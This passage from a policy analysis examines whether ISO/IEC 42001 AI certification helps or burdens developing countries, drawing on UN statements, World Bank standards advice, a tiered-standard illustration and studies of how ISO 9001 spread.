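The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, raised a broad version of this concern with the UN in July 2026. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) says that most developing countries lack the capabilities to build, govern and benefit from AI, and risk depending on foreign systems, some trained on those countries' own data. In February 2026, a South Centre programme officer who publishes under the single name Danish argued in a personal capacity that using one approach to AI regulation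 for every country would be counterproductive (*AI and the Global South*, 2026). Danish wants each country to choose its own "smart mix" of broad rules, industry-specific rules and voluntary measures, and to revise it as evidence comes in.

In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) add that many governments are short of technology, money and working institutions when they choose AI rules. Like Danish, they write mainly about AI governance in general, not ISO/IEC 42001. Most of their objections apply to a voluntary standard only if firms have to adopt it in practice.

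### When buyers leave no choice

The Nairobi company can refuse the Dutch retailer's request for a certificate, but if every European retailer makes the same request, refusing means giving up sales to all of them. According to the de facto compulsion argument, a certificate is no longer voluntary in practice once enough buyers demand it.

Certificates can also make a well-run firm lose customers it already had. In the earlier signalling example, the buyer gains $30,000 from a well-run supplier and loses $60,000 from a badly run one. Suppose now that seven of the ten suppliers are well run. Without certificates, the buyer makes $3,000 on an average contract and is willing to deal with any of them. Then six of the good suppliers get certified, and the seventh can't afford to. The uncertified suppliers are now one good firm and three bad ones. The buyer would lose an average of $37,500 by choosing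 among them, so the seventh firm loses its market even though it is as well run as before.

Cai and Guan describe similar pressure from the EU's AI Act. Countries that want access to the European market or European development money tend to copy EU requirements into their own laws. American influence spreads more through cloud platforms, access to AI models, chip supplies and technical standards than through treaties. A large buyer's purchasing conditions could have much the same effect even if no government acted.

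Some people would welcome a move away from voluntary certification. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, suggests this could happen once shared standards exist, and wants AI companies to disclose more about their systems. It also advocates AI that benefits everyone, so it evidently doesn't think stricter certification threatens that aim.

Defenders of standards can reply that the buyer imposes the certificate requirement, and that without certificates the buyer might choose a famous supplier instead. The compulsion argument holds only if most buyers in a market insist on the certificate and refuse other evidence, such as test results, and if sellers have few other markets to sell in.

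### Costs that don't shrink with the firm

A company with five employees needs an AI policy, a risk assessment and an internal audit, just as a company with 500 does. The fixed-cost argument is that paying for these takes a larger share of a small company's income. The audit rules support this argument because they require far more audit days per person for small companies than for large ones.

For similar reasons, Danish objects to placing the same compliance burden on every AI model. A large firm's model for the general public might deserve heavier rules than a tool that a firm trains on its own customer data and uses only internally. ISO/IEC 42001 partly allows for this, because a company can leave out controls it doesn't need, but even the smallest company must meet the requirements in clauses 4 to 10.

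The burden could be worse if it comes early. Cai and Guan acknowledge that EU rules give a government with few specialists a clear and respected template, but warn that compliance costs may arrive before a country has developed its own capacity to innovate. An established exporter can pay for an audit out of existing sales, while a new company may have to pay before it has made any.

Exporters of other goods already have this problem. Down To Earth's *Global standards drive trade but widen gap between rich and poor countries* reports a World Bank warning about standards of all kinds, which now affect almost 90 percent of world trade, up from 15 percent in the late 1990s. Aluminium producers in Mozambique and nitrogen-fertiliser exporters in Egypt are especially vulnerable to the reporting rules of the EU's carbon border levy. But the levy is law, so it probably affects exporters more than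 a voluntary certificate would.

Total exports may not show how many firms certification drives out of foreign markets. Suppose a country has 100 AI exporters, of which 80 sell $30,000 a year abroad and 20 sell $500,000. Certification costs each of them $40,000 over three years. At a profit of 20 percent, a firm has to export about $67,000 a year to cover that, so the 80 small exporters drop out. If the other 20 then increase their foreign sales by a quarter, the country's annual exports rise from $12.4 million to $12.5 million, even though it has lost four-fifths of its exporters.

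The direct reply to the fixed-cost argument is that confusion over standards already costs small firms money. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's charitable arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) find that firms don't know which AI standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Like ICC, they expect more overlap between rules to make market entry easier. The fixed-cost argument therefore holds only if certification adds to a small firm's existing costs instead of replacing some of them, and if neither buyers nor governments will help pay.

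### Paperwork in place of testing

Certification may displace safety work even at firms that can afford it. The argument is that people who prepare documents for foreign buyers have less time to find and fix safety problems at home.

The same could happen in governments. Cai and Guan think the most pressing concerns in many developing countries are early warnings for farmers, public health, access to education and digital identity, rather than catastrophic risks from frontier AI (the most advanced models). They also point out that when a country borrows rules from several foreign sources, its regulators have to resolve the conflicts between them. Suppose a regulator assigns two of its five technical staff to compare foreign rules and decide which certificates to recognise. Only three remain to check whether a flood-warning system works in villages, or whether a digital identity system is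 denying people their benefits.

Cai and Guan would judge inclusion by whether a country can evaluate models, regulate what its public bodies buy, build datasets and get computing power. The South Centre likewise asks for institutions that can test, evaluate and verify AI systems. Certification could crowd out this kind of work.

But not all the time that goes to certification would otherwise have gone to safety. Suppose a firm's engineers give up 30 days of testing a year to prepare for an audit, and the auditor's questions prompt 15 days of tests that the firm would never have run. The firm's testing falls by 15 days. A firm that did only five days of testing can lose at most those five, so the same audit would raise its testing by ten days. Certification therefore displaces the most testing at firms that already do a lot of it, and some countries may have few such firms.

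Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 would add that its risk and impact assessments are safety work, and perhaps the first that many firms have done. The displacement argument holds only if the same scarce people do both compliance and safety work, and if they were doing more useful safety work before they took on the paperwork.

### Whose risks, languages and institutions

People who write a standard start from the problems they know. Experts from countries with strong regulators may assume that a company can always ask a regulator for advice, and experts who test software in English may not notice that a method works badly in Swahili. According to the agenda-setting argument, countries that don't take part in drafting will later have to follow rules designed for other countries' risks, languages and institutions.

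Cai and Guan write that developing countries have the most influence in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. But much of the detailed work on AI standards happens in ISO, ITU and the engineers' association IEEE, where few of these countries can contribute much technical expertise. Investment is also concentrated, with American companies receiving about 83 percent of private AI investment worldwide in 2025 ($285.9 billion of $344.7 billion). Cai and Guan argue that countries with large AI companies can more easily turn those companies' safety practices and evaluation methods into de facto standards. Standards committees may then be choosing among methods that a few firms already use.

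The number of meetings is another obstacle. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) says that overlapping forums and competing approaches have in some cases pushed developing countries' priorities aside. A ministry with two AI specialists can't send them to every UN dialogue, AI summit and standards meeting. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) reports that small developing countries also struggle to take part in agreements that set AI rules alongside trade terms.

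Some developing countries are weaker than others, however. Cai and Guan think India can use its large market and its diplomacy to influence AI rules, while many small island states depend on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. If they are right, AI standards might widen the gap between India and small island states such as Fiji, as well as the gap between rich and poor countries.

Countries can sometimes change the agenda without going through ISO, as they did with languages. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading AI companies and Indian developers committed to strengthening evaluations across languages and cultures. The commitment suggests that existing tests don't cover those languages well. Both the commitment and the system for reporting progress on it are voluntary.

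The agenda-setting argument applies less to ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each company set its own risk criteria. The Nairobi company can put errors in Swahili at the top of its list. The argument applies more to standards for particular tests because they leave less room for local choices.

Experts from developing countries would also have to want something different from what the committees write, and they don't always. Data Privacy Brasil's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), a submission to the same UN dialogue, calls for mandatory data protection and human rights assessments before organisations deploy AI, and lists the EU's AI Act among the useful starting points. Its supporters seem to want stricter requirements than ISO/IEC 42001 contains, and they don't object to borrowing from Europe.

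### What governments said at the UN

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's General Debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. On 23 September, the Security Council held a briefing on the risks of frontier AI.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He was referring to proposals to slow the development of frontier AI, not to ISO standards. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Dar took those proposals seriously. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he feared that a few countries or companies would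 set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. A safety agenda could then become a "strategy of technological exclusion".

A firm without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may lose customers, but it can still use and build AI. Restrictions on frontier AI could cut a whole country off from the technology, a much more serious exclusion. Dar's speech is therefore weak evidence about ISO standards. It supports the agenda-setting argument in one respect, because Dar objected to a handful of companies or capitals deciding how to manage risks that everyone bears. Dar also asked for guardrails and regulation, so the objection was not to rules as such.

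At the briefing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for common standards for measuring frontier AI's capabilities and assessing its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, made the complaint closest to the debate over ISO. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, paraphrases Wagner as saying that developing nations should not simply receive standards and norms they had too little part in creating. Wagner was speaking about AI norms in general, but the complaint would apply to any standard that a country adopts without helping to write it.

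Other governments wanted different things. In the General Debate, Barbados argued that every state should have the chance to shape AI rules, and South Africa asked for an African role in setting them. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, complained more about the emphasis on danger: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." More seats on standards committees might satisfy Barbados and South Africa, but they would do less for Nigeria if the committees then wrote stricter rules.

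India has asked for both AI standards and national autonomy. *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'* (George, 2025) shows that in September 2025 India's representative reminded the Security Council of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's call for AI governance and standards that address risks and build trust. A year later, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. The two positions are compatible if countries can follow different rules and still accept one another's assessments. The South Centre makes a similar request under the heading "Interoperability, not uniformity".

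Companies' public statements probably make certification look easier than it is. Snode and Aventra both advertised their certificates, but a company that abandoned an audit, or lost a contract because it had no certificate, has little reason to tell anyone. A survey of exporters would be more likely to find such companies.

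## The case for adapting standards to local capacity first

On a third view, whether AI standards help or harm a developing country depends on the order in which it adopts them. A country may get skills as well as costs if it builds up to ISO/IEC 42001, but mostly costs if it requires the standard before it has any auditors.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) is the main statement of this view. It covers many kinds of standards, from those for shipping containers to those for school lessons. ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, sat on its advisory panel, but the report is more critical of international standards than ISO's own publications. Its advice is general, so applying it to ISO/IEC 42001 takes some guesswork.

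### Adapt, align, author

The World Bank recommends a sequence it calls "adapt, align, author". A country with little capacity first adapts international standards to local conditions in its domestic rules. It aligns those rules with the international standards as its firms and institutions improve, and eventually its experts help write new ones. A country can be at different steps in different fields. Ethiopia is writing standards for teff, a local grain, while adapting standards in other areas.

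How far a country should adapt a standard depends on its compliance capacity, which includes firms' ability to meet the standard, the laboratories and auditors that can check them, and the government's ability to enforce it. The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively*, part of the same report, compares this capacity with a standard's ambition, meaning how strict it is and how much it covers. If ambition far exceeds capacity, the country should lower the standard or build capacity, and preferably do some of both. If capacity exceeds ambition, it should raise the standard.

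Ethiopia has fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards, while Germany has 12,000. If Ethiopia required every company that uses AI to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, most companies would probably wait years for an audit or ignore the law. The World Bank warns that such requirements lead to uneven enforcement and corruption. Some governments copy strict rules without expecting to enforce them, which development researchers call isomorphic mimicry. The World Bank finds the clearest evidence of this in environmental policy, where some poor countries have stricter rules on paper than middle-income ones.

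China's "barefoot doctors" are one of its examples of a better sequence. In 1965, China began training a paramedic for each village in basics such as first aid and disease prevention, instead of waiting until it had enough fully trained doctors. In 1984, it required the paramedics to pass new professional tests. The comparison with AI is imperfect because barefoot doctors brought care to villages that had little, while a weak AI rule might cover a system that a bank would have launched anyway.

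Adapting a standard can also mean changing what it covers. Okolo and Raji (2026) point out in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy has its own risk categories, which include environmental harm and the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity. An adapted standard could be stricter than the original in places. For example, Kenya could add a requirement to test software in Swahili.

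### One rule for exporters and another at home

Foreign buyers won't relax their requirements for suppliers from poor countries. The World Bank therefore suggests a dual regime, in which exporters meet the international standard unchanged, with help from their government, while firms that sell only at home follow an adapted one. The Nairobi company would still need a full ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the Dutch retailer, but a rival selling similar software only to Kenyan shops would not. A dual regime spares firms that sell only at home the cost of certification, but it doesn't reduce an exporter's audit bill unless the government pays part of it.

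Kenyan farming has elements of both regimes. GLOBALG.A.P. is a voluntary international standard for good farming practice. The World Bank's *Making Standards a Springboard for Development, Rather Than a Straitjacket* cites efforts in Kenya to offer farmers a simplified version of its requirements, so that they can start with what they can manage and improve gradually as they prepare for full compliance. According to GLOBALG.A.P.'s *Capacity building projects*, in 2021 and early 2022 its secretariat and the UN's industrial development agency trained other Kenyan producers to meet international requirements, as part of a programme to increase exports to Europe.

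The Kenyan government planned to make farmers follow KS 1758, the country's own code for fruit, vegetables and flowers. FarmBizAfrica's *State reverses plans on horticulture standard being mandatory for farmers* gives a rough estimate that the full measures would cost each farmer more than 250,000 shillings. Smallholders earn about 21,000 shillings a month from these crops, so they would lose roughly a year's income from them. The government reversed its plan, and small farms were to get a reduced set of requirements. The Agriculture and Food Authority has since described the code as voluntary, according to Kilimo News' *The KS 1758 Standard is voluntary for horticulture farmers*. The code covers far more than food safety, and a later draft, the Kenya Bureau of Standards' *Horticulture industry* (2025), has sections on energy management, biodiversity and workers' welfare.

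The simplified farm requirements help exports only if enough farmers go on to meet the full standard, or if buyers accept the simplified one. Farm standards may also be easier to simplify than AI management standards. A farmer can start with clean packaging and leave energy management for later, but an incomplete risk assessment may miss the most important risk.

### When to make a standard mandatory

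The World Bank gives governments two decision trees, the first of which is for voluntary standards. A government asks whether private parties have a reason to write the standard, whether the people it affects are involved, whether competing standards are causing confusion, and whether dominant firms could use the standard to keep out rivals. If the government finds no problem, it should leave the standard to the market. Otherwise, it can bring people together, support mutual recognition or enforce competition law, but it should not write the technical content.

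Developing countries send few experts to ISO committees, which limits their involvement in standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. A government following the World Bank's advice would help local experts take part rather than write a rival standard.

The second tree is for technical regulations, which the World Bank calls "mandatory standards". The government first asks whether a problem requires regulation, and then whether a mandatory standard would work better than, say, financial incentives or public information. If so, it checks whether an international standard meets the need. If none does, it adapts one or writes its own. It also checks whether firms can comply and officials can enforce the rule, and builds that capacity if they can't.

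The first question would probably rule out the complaint-sorting software, since a misdirected complaint rarely does lasting harm. Software that decides who gets a loan might get past that question. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on wrongful refusals, so the government would also need a product test.

The World Bank recommends mandatory testing and certification of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and medical diagnosis before whole populations are exposed to it. This is hard to reconcile with matching rules to capacity, because a country with no AI laboratory can't test a diagnostic system. For testing in general, the World Bank says countries can share expensive laboratories with their neighbours or send tests abroad. That would work for AI only if the laboratory had suitable local data and people who spoke the patients' languages.

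### What a tiered AI standard might look like

A tiered standard has several levels of strictness, usually with the full international standard at the top. The levels use the same terms, and a firm that meets a higher one also meets those below it. *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards*, a CEN-CENELEC interview with the people who wrote the World Bank's report, calls for tiers in international standards from the outset, so that firms don't face "a cliff they cannot scale". It cites EU vehicle emissions limits, which tightened over three decades and which China and India followed.

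But all carmakers in a market had to move up together. Rwanda's programme for small firms is closer to what an AI standard would need, because each firm begins from its own starting point. Since 2017 the programme has helped more than 1,000 firms assess their practices and work towards international standards, according to the World Bank. ISO has also published ISO 50005, a guide for smaller organisations on setting up an energy management system in phases.

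The table below is an illustration, not a proposal from ISO or the World Bank. It applies three tiers to three imaginary Kenyan organisations: a firm that sells complaint-sorting software to local shops, a ministry that uses AI to decide which families get drought payments, and a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants.

| | Three-person firm | Ministry | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
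| Management | One person in charge, a list of AI systems, a short risk and impact assessment, and a log of failures | Tier 1, plus an AI policy, staff training, checks on suppliers and an internal audit | All of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Testing | The firm's own tests in English and Swahili before each release | Outside tests before launch and every year, in the languages claimants use | Outside tests for errors and bias before launch and every year |
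| Who checks | A local assessor, one day a year | The national audit office, every year | An accredited certification body |
| Next step | Tier 2 if it grows or sells a riskier product | Tier 3 within five years | None |

The three-person firm would save the most. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the starting figure for its initial audit is 6.5 days if the firm both builds and sells AI. At the $1,500 a day assumed earlier for a European certification body, that audit and two surveillance audits would cost $16,250 over three years, compared with $750 for three one-day visits from a local assessor at $250 a day.

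The ministry is the difficult case because it has few AI specialists, but its mistakes could leave families without food. If the tiers depended only on capacity, it would get fairly light rules for the most dangerous system in the table. So in this example, the management requirements depend on what an organisation can do, and the testing depends on how much harm its AI could cause. If the ministry couldn't find anyone to do the tests, it would have to delay the launch.

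The World Bank advises keeping the number of tiers small and suggests that they may be better used as guidance than for certifying firms. With guidance alone, the three-person firm would have no certificate to show its customers, but nobody could mistake a basic certificate for a full one.

### Objections to adapting

The Dutch retailer has no obvious reason to accept a tier 1 certificate. A firm that starts at tier 1 will need a full audit if it later wants to export. How much of its earlier work it can reuse depends on how its country adapted the standard. The World Bank advises countries to keep the international standard's structure and terms and to list every departure from it. Even then, foreign buyers would probably recognise the tiers more readily if ISO had written them.

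A basic certificate could also make the full one less valuable. The World Bank itself warns that overlapping standards "dilute the signaling effect". It wants countries to use international standards unchanged whenever they can, in line with WTO agreements, though those agreements give developing countries some room to depart from the standards. Suppose, using the gains and losses from the earlier signalling example, that six suppliers have full certificates and are all well run, while four have basic certificates and two of those are badly run. A buyer who can't tell the certificates apart makes an average of $12,000 per contract, compared with $30,000 from the six alone, so the six lose part of the benefit of the full audits they paid for.

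Two regimes also cost more to run than one, because somebody has to write the adapted standard, update it when ISO revises the original, and train assessors to use it. If this work cost $150,000 over three years, each firm's share would be $300 among 500 firms but $15,000 among ten. The larger share would nearly cancel the $15,500 that each three-person firm would save on audits. Small countries might do better to share an adapted standard with their neighbours.

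Even that saving applies only to firms that would otherwise have paid for full certification, and most firms that sell only at home probably wouldn't have sought it. The World Bank accepts that adapting the strictness of a voluntary standard may be less urgent because nobody has to adopt it. The cost argument for adapting is therefore much stronger if a government plans to write ISO/IEC 42001 into law or require it of its own suppliers.

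The most serious objection to adapting standards is that weaker rules may leave people less protected. Defenders of adaptation reply that a strict rule protects nobody if firms ignore it. Suppose a strict rule prevents 90 percent of harmful errors at firms that follow it, and an adapted rule prevents 50 percent. If 20 percent of firms follow the strict rule, it prevents 18 percent of all harmful errors. If 80 percent follow the adapted rule, it prevents 40 percent. But once about 45 percent of firms are able and willing to follow the strict rule, it protects more people than the adapted rule, and keeping the adapted rule does harm.

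A government may not switch at that point. The World Bank calls adaptation a "second-best option" because lenient rules can become permanent and local industries can influence how they are written. National standards bodies may also have a financial reason to keep the rules lenient. In lower-middle-income countries, they get nearly 40 percent of their revenue from testing and certification, and easier certificates may sell better. An expiry date on the adapted rule would help, though a government can extend it.

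A rule that is too ambitious at first can also push firms to improve. The World Bank gives the example of China, where ratifying the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged producers to develop cleaner technology. But China had far more industrial capacity than most low-income countries do.

### Countries that reject a standard instead of adapting it

The poorest countries may not be taking the first step, which is to adapt standards to local capacity. In its survey with ISO, the World Bank found that national standards bodies in low-income countries tend to reject an international standard they can't comply with rather than adopt a weaker version. Bodies in richer countries with limited capacity are more likely to weaken it. Only 13 of the 24 low-income bodies that belong to ISO answered, so a few different answers could have changed the result. Adaptation is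 also uncommon in general. Across all income groups, the bodies adopt without changes more than 90 percent of the ISO standards they consider, and when they do make changes, the main reason is local climate.

Rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 may be sensible for a national standards body with few staff, even though the country's exporters would still face buyers who demand it and the body would have less reason to learn how the standard works. The median standards body in a low-income country published 80 standards in 2024, and some of these bodies told the World Bank that they reject international standards as too complex. Rewriting a complex AI standard would be even harder than adopting one. If ISO wrote a simpler tier itself, these countries could adopt it without rewriting it.

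It is hard to predict whether countries that adapt a standard first would later raise it. The report's authors told CEN-CENELEC they were surprised by how little robust data exists on the economic and social effects of standards. Much of the case for adapting first therefore rests on individual successes such as China's village doctors, and countries that adapted a standard but never raised it are less likely to be cited as examples.

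## How ISO 9001 spread to developing countries

There is far more data on ISO 9001, because firms have held certificates for almost four decades and ISO has counts by country from 1993 onwards. The local-demand and compulsion arguments both rely on the common account that firms in developing countries adopted the standard because foreign buyers demanded it. If that account is wrong, requests like the Dutch retailer's may stay rare, and AI certificates may bring developing countries neither the costs nor the skills that people predict.

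Firms can seek ISO 9001 certificates for different reasons. A Kenyan company that makes electrical cable, for example, might seek one because a German customer won't buy without it, because a rival has one, or because its managers think better procedures will cut waste. Researchers call these reasons coercion, imitation and efficiency. Kenya's total rises by one whatever the reason, so researchers can't infer the reason from the total alone.

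### From a British standard to a European requirement

ISO released the ISO 9000 series in 1987, based on BS 5750, a British quality standard from 1979. Britain already had about 6,000 BS 5750 certificates by then (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002, *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*). Until the end of 2000, a firm could be certified to any of three standards, ISO 9001, 9002 or 9003. ISO then merged them, so older certificate counts cover all three.

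Much of the early pressure to adopt ISO 9000 came from governments. The first demand for the standards came from energy, defence and telecommunications equipment, industries in which the state was often the customer, the producer or both. The British government supported the promotion of ISO 9000 abroad. In 1989, the European Community wrote ISO 9000 into its system for testing and certifying products, so manufacturers could use it to help show that they met European rules (Neumayer and Perkins, 2004, *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*). Demand also came from private buyers, and more than half of the large firms in a 1991 survey of five European countries required certified supplies.

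Guler and colleagues give these counts of certificates:

| Country | September 1993 | December 1998 |
|---|---:|---:|
| United Kingdom | 28,096 | 58,963 |
| South Africa | 1,007 | 2,166 |
| Brazil | 113 | 3,712 |
| India | 73 | 3,344 |
| China | 35 | 8,245 |
| Kenya | 0 | 416 |
| Vietnam | 0 | 29 |
| Nigeria | 0 | 20 |
| Algeria | 0 | 2 |
| World | 46,571 | 271,847 |

The United Kingdom's share of certificates fell from 60 percent to 22 percent in just over five years. The timing fits the common account, since Europe adopted the standard first and its suppliers followed. But Algeria and Nigeria sold oil and gas to Europe throughout this period and had 22 certificates between them in 1998, so European fuel buyers evidently didn't require certification.

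### States, multinationals and trading partners

Guler and colleagues tested the explanations on 468 yearly observations from 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. Their main method was a fixed-effects negative binomial regression, which suits counts that range from zero to tens of thousands and removes differences between countries that stay the same over time. They measured each possible cause a year before the certificates, so that a rise in certificates couldn't explain an earlier rise in, for example, foreign investment.

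Two of their measures are proxies for powerful buyers: government consumption as a share of the economy, and the stock of foreign investment, which indicates how many multinationals operate in the country. The third measures trade ties. For each trading partner, they squared its share of the country's trade and multiplied the result by the partner's number of certificates. A partner with 10,000 certificates and half of a country's trade adds 2,500 to the score, while the same partner with a tenth of the trade adds only 100.

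The fourth measure tracks imitation by how closely a country's mix of traded goods resembles that of heavily certified countries, regardless of who its customers are. Firms that sell the same goods are likely to watch one another. The right-hand column below converts the coefficients into the extra certificates associated with a doubling of each factor.

| Factor | Coefficient | If the factor doubles |
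|---|---:|---:|
| Trade ties to countries with many certificates | 0.722 | +65% |
| Government consumption | 0.463 | +38% |
| Foreign investment | 0.369 | +29% |
| Similar goods to those of certified countries | 0.146 | +11% |

All four are statistically significant. A fifth measure, the number of technical publications per person, had a coefficient of 0.017, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results look like good evidence for buyer pressure, with imitation playing a smaller part.

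These results are less clear than they look, because the trade measure adds imports to exports. A country that buys a lot from Germany scores as high as one that sells a lot to Germany, though only the seller faces demands from German customers. Guler and colleagues accept that trade ties may carry buyers' demands, shared professional norms and copying all at once. Government consumption is also a rough measure of government purchasing, since it includes spending on schools and hospitals. When Guler and colleagues switched to ordinary regression, only foreign investment and trade ties stayed significant, although they think that method suits the data badly.

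Kenya went from no certificates to 416, although it was one of only two countries whose mix of traded goods was, on balance, unlike that of the heavily certified countries. Kenyan firms are therefore unlikely to have sought certification to copy rivals in the same export markets. The remaining possible explanations are customers, multinationals, the government and the firms' own plans.

The sample also leans towards richer countries. Average income per person was $9,511 in the countries that Guler and colleagues included, compared with $6,284 in those they left out for lack of data. Their figures start in 1993, so they missed the years when the standard first spread in Europe.

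### From European buyers to firms that never export

A country's total can't show whether its certified firms are the ones with European customers, so Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. Corbett tested the account that European firms were the first to seek certificates in large numbers and then required their suppliers, including those abroad, to do the same. In this account, the standard then spread within the suppliers' countries to many firms that didn't export directly to Europe.

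Corbett identified four conditions that must hold if supply chains contributed to this spread, and tested the matching hypotheses on the firms' data. The results were consistent with part of the spread moving up supply chains, from customers to suppliers. Corbett writes that firms exporting goods to a country may also be importing its management practices.

The qualification "part of" matters because certification can also spread between local companies. Suppose the Kenyan cable maker gets a certificate for its German customer, then asks the local company that supplies its plastic coating to get one too. A third company may copy them, or may find certification cheaper because Kenya now has auditors. The German customer started this process, but only the cable maker needed a certificate to export. Corbett's evidence therefore explains how the standard enters a country better than why it keeps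 spreading there. It also covers only nine of the 152 countries that had certified sites by the end of 2003.

*A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000* (Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett, 2007) used nine years of data on 56 countries to compare several networks through which one country might influence another. ISO 9000 spread mainly between neighbours and between trading partners, and countries that started later adopted it faster. The trade result supports the buyer account. The effect of distance is harder to interpret, because neighbours trade a lot but also share consultants, auditors and business news.

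Of the 38,495 Slovenian firms that Javorcik and Sawada studied, 668 got an ISO certificate, and larger firms, more profitable firms and exporters were more likely to do so. An exporter may get certified because its customers insist, or because it is well run and can afford the audit. A researcher who sees only that exporters hold more certificates will probably overestimate how often exporters got certified because buyers required it.

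Surveys give limited evidence of why firms adopt standards. Neumayer and Perkins cite surveys in which firms named market access and customer requirements as their leading motives for getting an ISO 9000 certificate. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports that quality and safety ranked first in a more recent survey with 861 responses, and that supplier requirements were among the reasons for everyday use. However, that survey covers standards of every kind, and most of the organisations that answered are European.

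### Why some countries adopted it and others didn't

Neumayer and Perkins covered more poor countries. They studied certificates per person in 130 countries, 107 of them developing, from 1995 to 2001. They included the previous year's certificates in the regression to account for existing certificates encouraging new ones. They also added conditions that might make certification more or less profitable, such as education and red tape, because they thought earlier work had given too little attention to efficiency.

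The table gives their results for the developing countries only. The last column converts each coefficient into a change in certificates in the same year.

| Factor | Coefficient | Change in certificates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exports to the EU and Japan, 5 points of GDP higher | 1.593 | +8% |
| Foreign investment relative to GDP, doubled | 0.040 | +3% |
| One more telephone line per 100 people | 0.025 | +3% |
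| Ten more years under European colonial rule | 0.001 | +1% |
| Manufacturing, 5 points of GDP higher | 0.007 | +4% |
| Secondary school enrolment, 10 points higher | 0.002 | +2% |
| Regulatory burden, one step up a five-point scale | −0.094 | −9% |
| Output per worker, doubled | −0.029 | −2% |

Every result except the one for foreign investment is significant. The yearly effects look small but build up, because 69 percent of any gain (on a logarithmic scale) carries over into the next year. If a country's exports to the EU and Japan stayed five percentage points of GDP higher, it would eventually have about 30 percent more certificates.

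The export result is the best evidence that buyers pressured firms in developing countries to get certified, since it counts only sales to places where certificates were already common. The results for education, regulation and output per worker suggest that firms also considered what they would gain. A factory with low productivity has more waste to cut, and one with educated staff can write the procedures more cheaply. Firms with no choice would presumably get certified whether or not it paid.

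The results conflict with those of Guler and colleagues on two points. Government involvement in the economy made no significant difference in the larger sample, although the two teams measured it differently. Foreign investment also mattered much less, since doubling it is associated with about 9 percent more certificates in developing countries even in the long run, compared with 29 percent in the earlier study. The evidence that multinationals brought ISO 9000 to developing countries is therefore weaker than the evidence that export customers did.

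Both claims remain inferences. Neumayer and Perkins write that their estimates provide little evidence about mechanisms, and they suspect, mainly from what firms say in surveys, that buyer pressure explains the trade results. They also compared countries without controlling for all the lasting differences between them, so an unmeasured one, such as business culture, could explain part of the export result.

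### Where the certificates are now

The ISO Survey is an annual count of certificates, most recently for 2024 (IAF CertSearch, *ISO Survey*). That year, 2.3 million sites were covered by 1,474,118 valid ISO 9001 certificates, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). China had 651,851 of the certificates, or 44 percent. India had 95,007, and Brazil, which ranked tenth, had 18,536. Together, these three developing countries held more than half of the world's certificates.

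China has about 460 ISO 9001 certificates per million people, not far behind Germany's 550, while India has about 65. The ten countries with the most certificates hold three-quarters of the total, and none of them is in Africa.

Africa had 11,210 ISO 9001 certificates in 2017, according to the ISO figures in ISO 9001 Checklist's *Is ISO 9001 Global?*. That was 1.1 percent of the world total, though Africa had about a sixth of the world's people. Even if its count had tripled by 2024, its share would be only 2.3 percent. Among low-income countries, Liberia had three certificates in 2016 and Afghanistan had 373. Contracts with foreign armies and aid agencies may explain the Afghan figure, which is probably not due to exports.

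Year-to-year comparisons of ISO's certificate counts are unreliable. ISO counted 1,265,216 certificates in 2022 and 837,978 in 2023, a fall of a third. The 2024 count was 76 percent higher than the 2023 count. It is very unlikely that so many firms gave up their certificates and then regained them within a year. Kline, in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, warns that the 2023 figures aren't comparable with earlier ones and notes that ISO published no historical comparison that year.

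The 2024 figures come from IAF CertSearch, an online database of certificates. Early that year it held roughly half of the world's accredited management system certificates, according to IAF (2024). The IAF required certification bodies to use the database from October, but Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, doesn't enforce the rule. Its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns certification bodies that publishing the data voluntarily may breach accreditation law, so the German count may be too low.

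The survey counts only certificates from accredited certification bodies, as Harmes-Liedtke (2020) explains in *QI Data*, so it may miss more certificates in countries where accredited auditors are scarce. The next counts may be even harder to compare, because ISO scheduled a new edition of the standard for 16 September 2026 and certified firms will take time to move to it.

But changes in reporting can't explain the long-term trend. China went from 35 certificates in 1993 to 57,783 in 2001, when the United Kingdom still had more. China now has more than ten times its 2001 total.

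### When a certificate was a condition of market access

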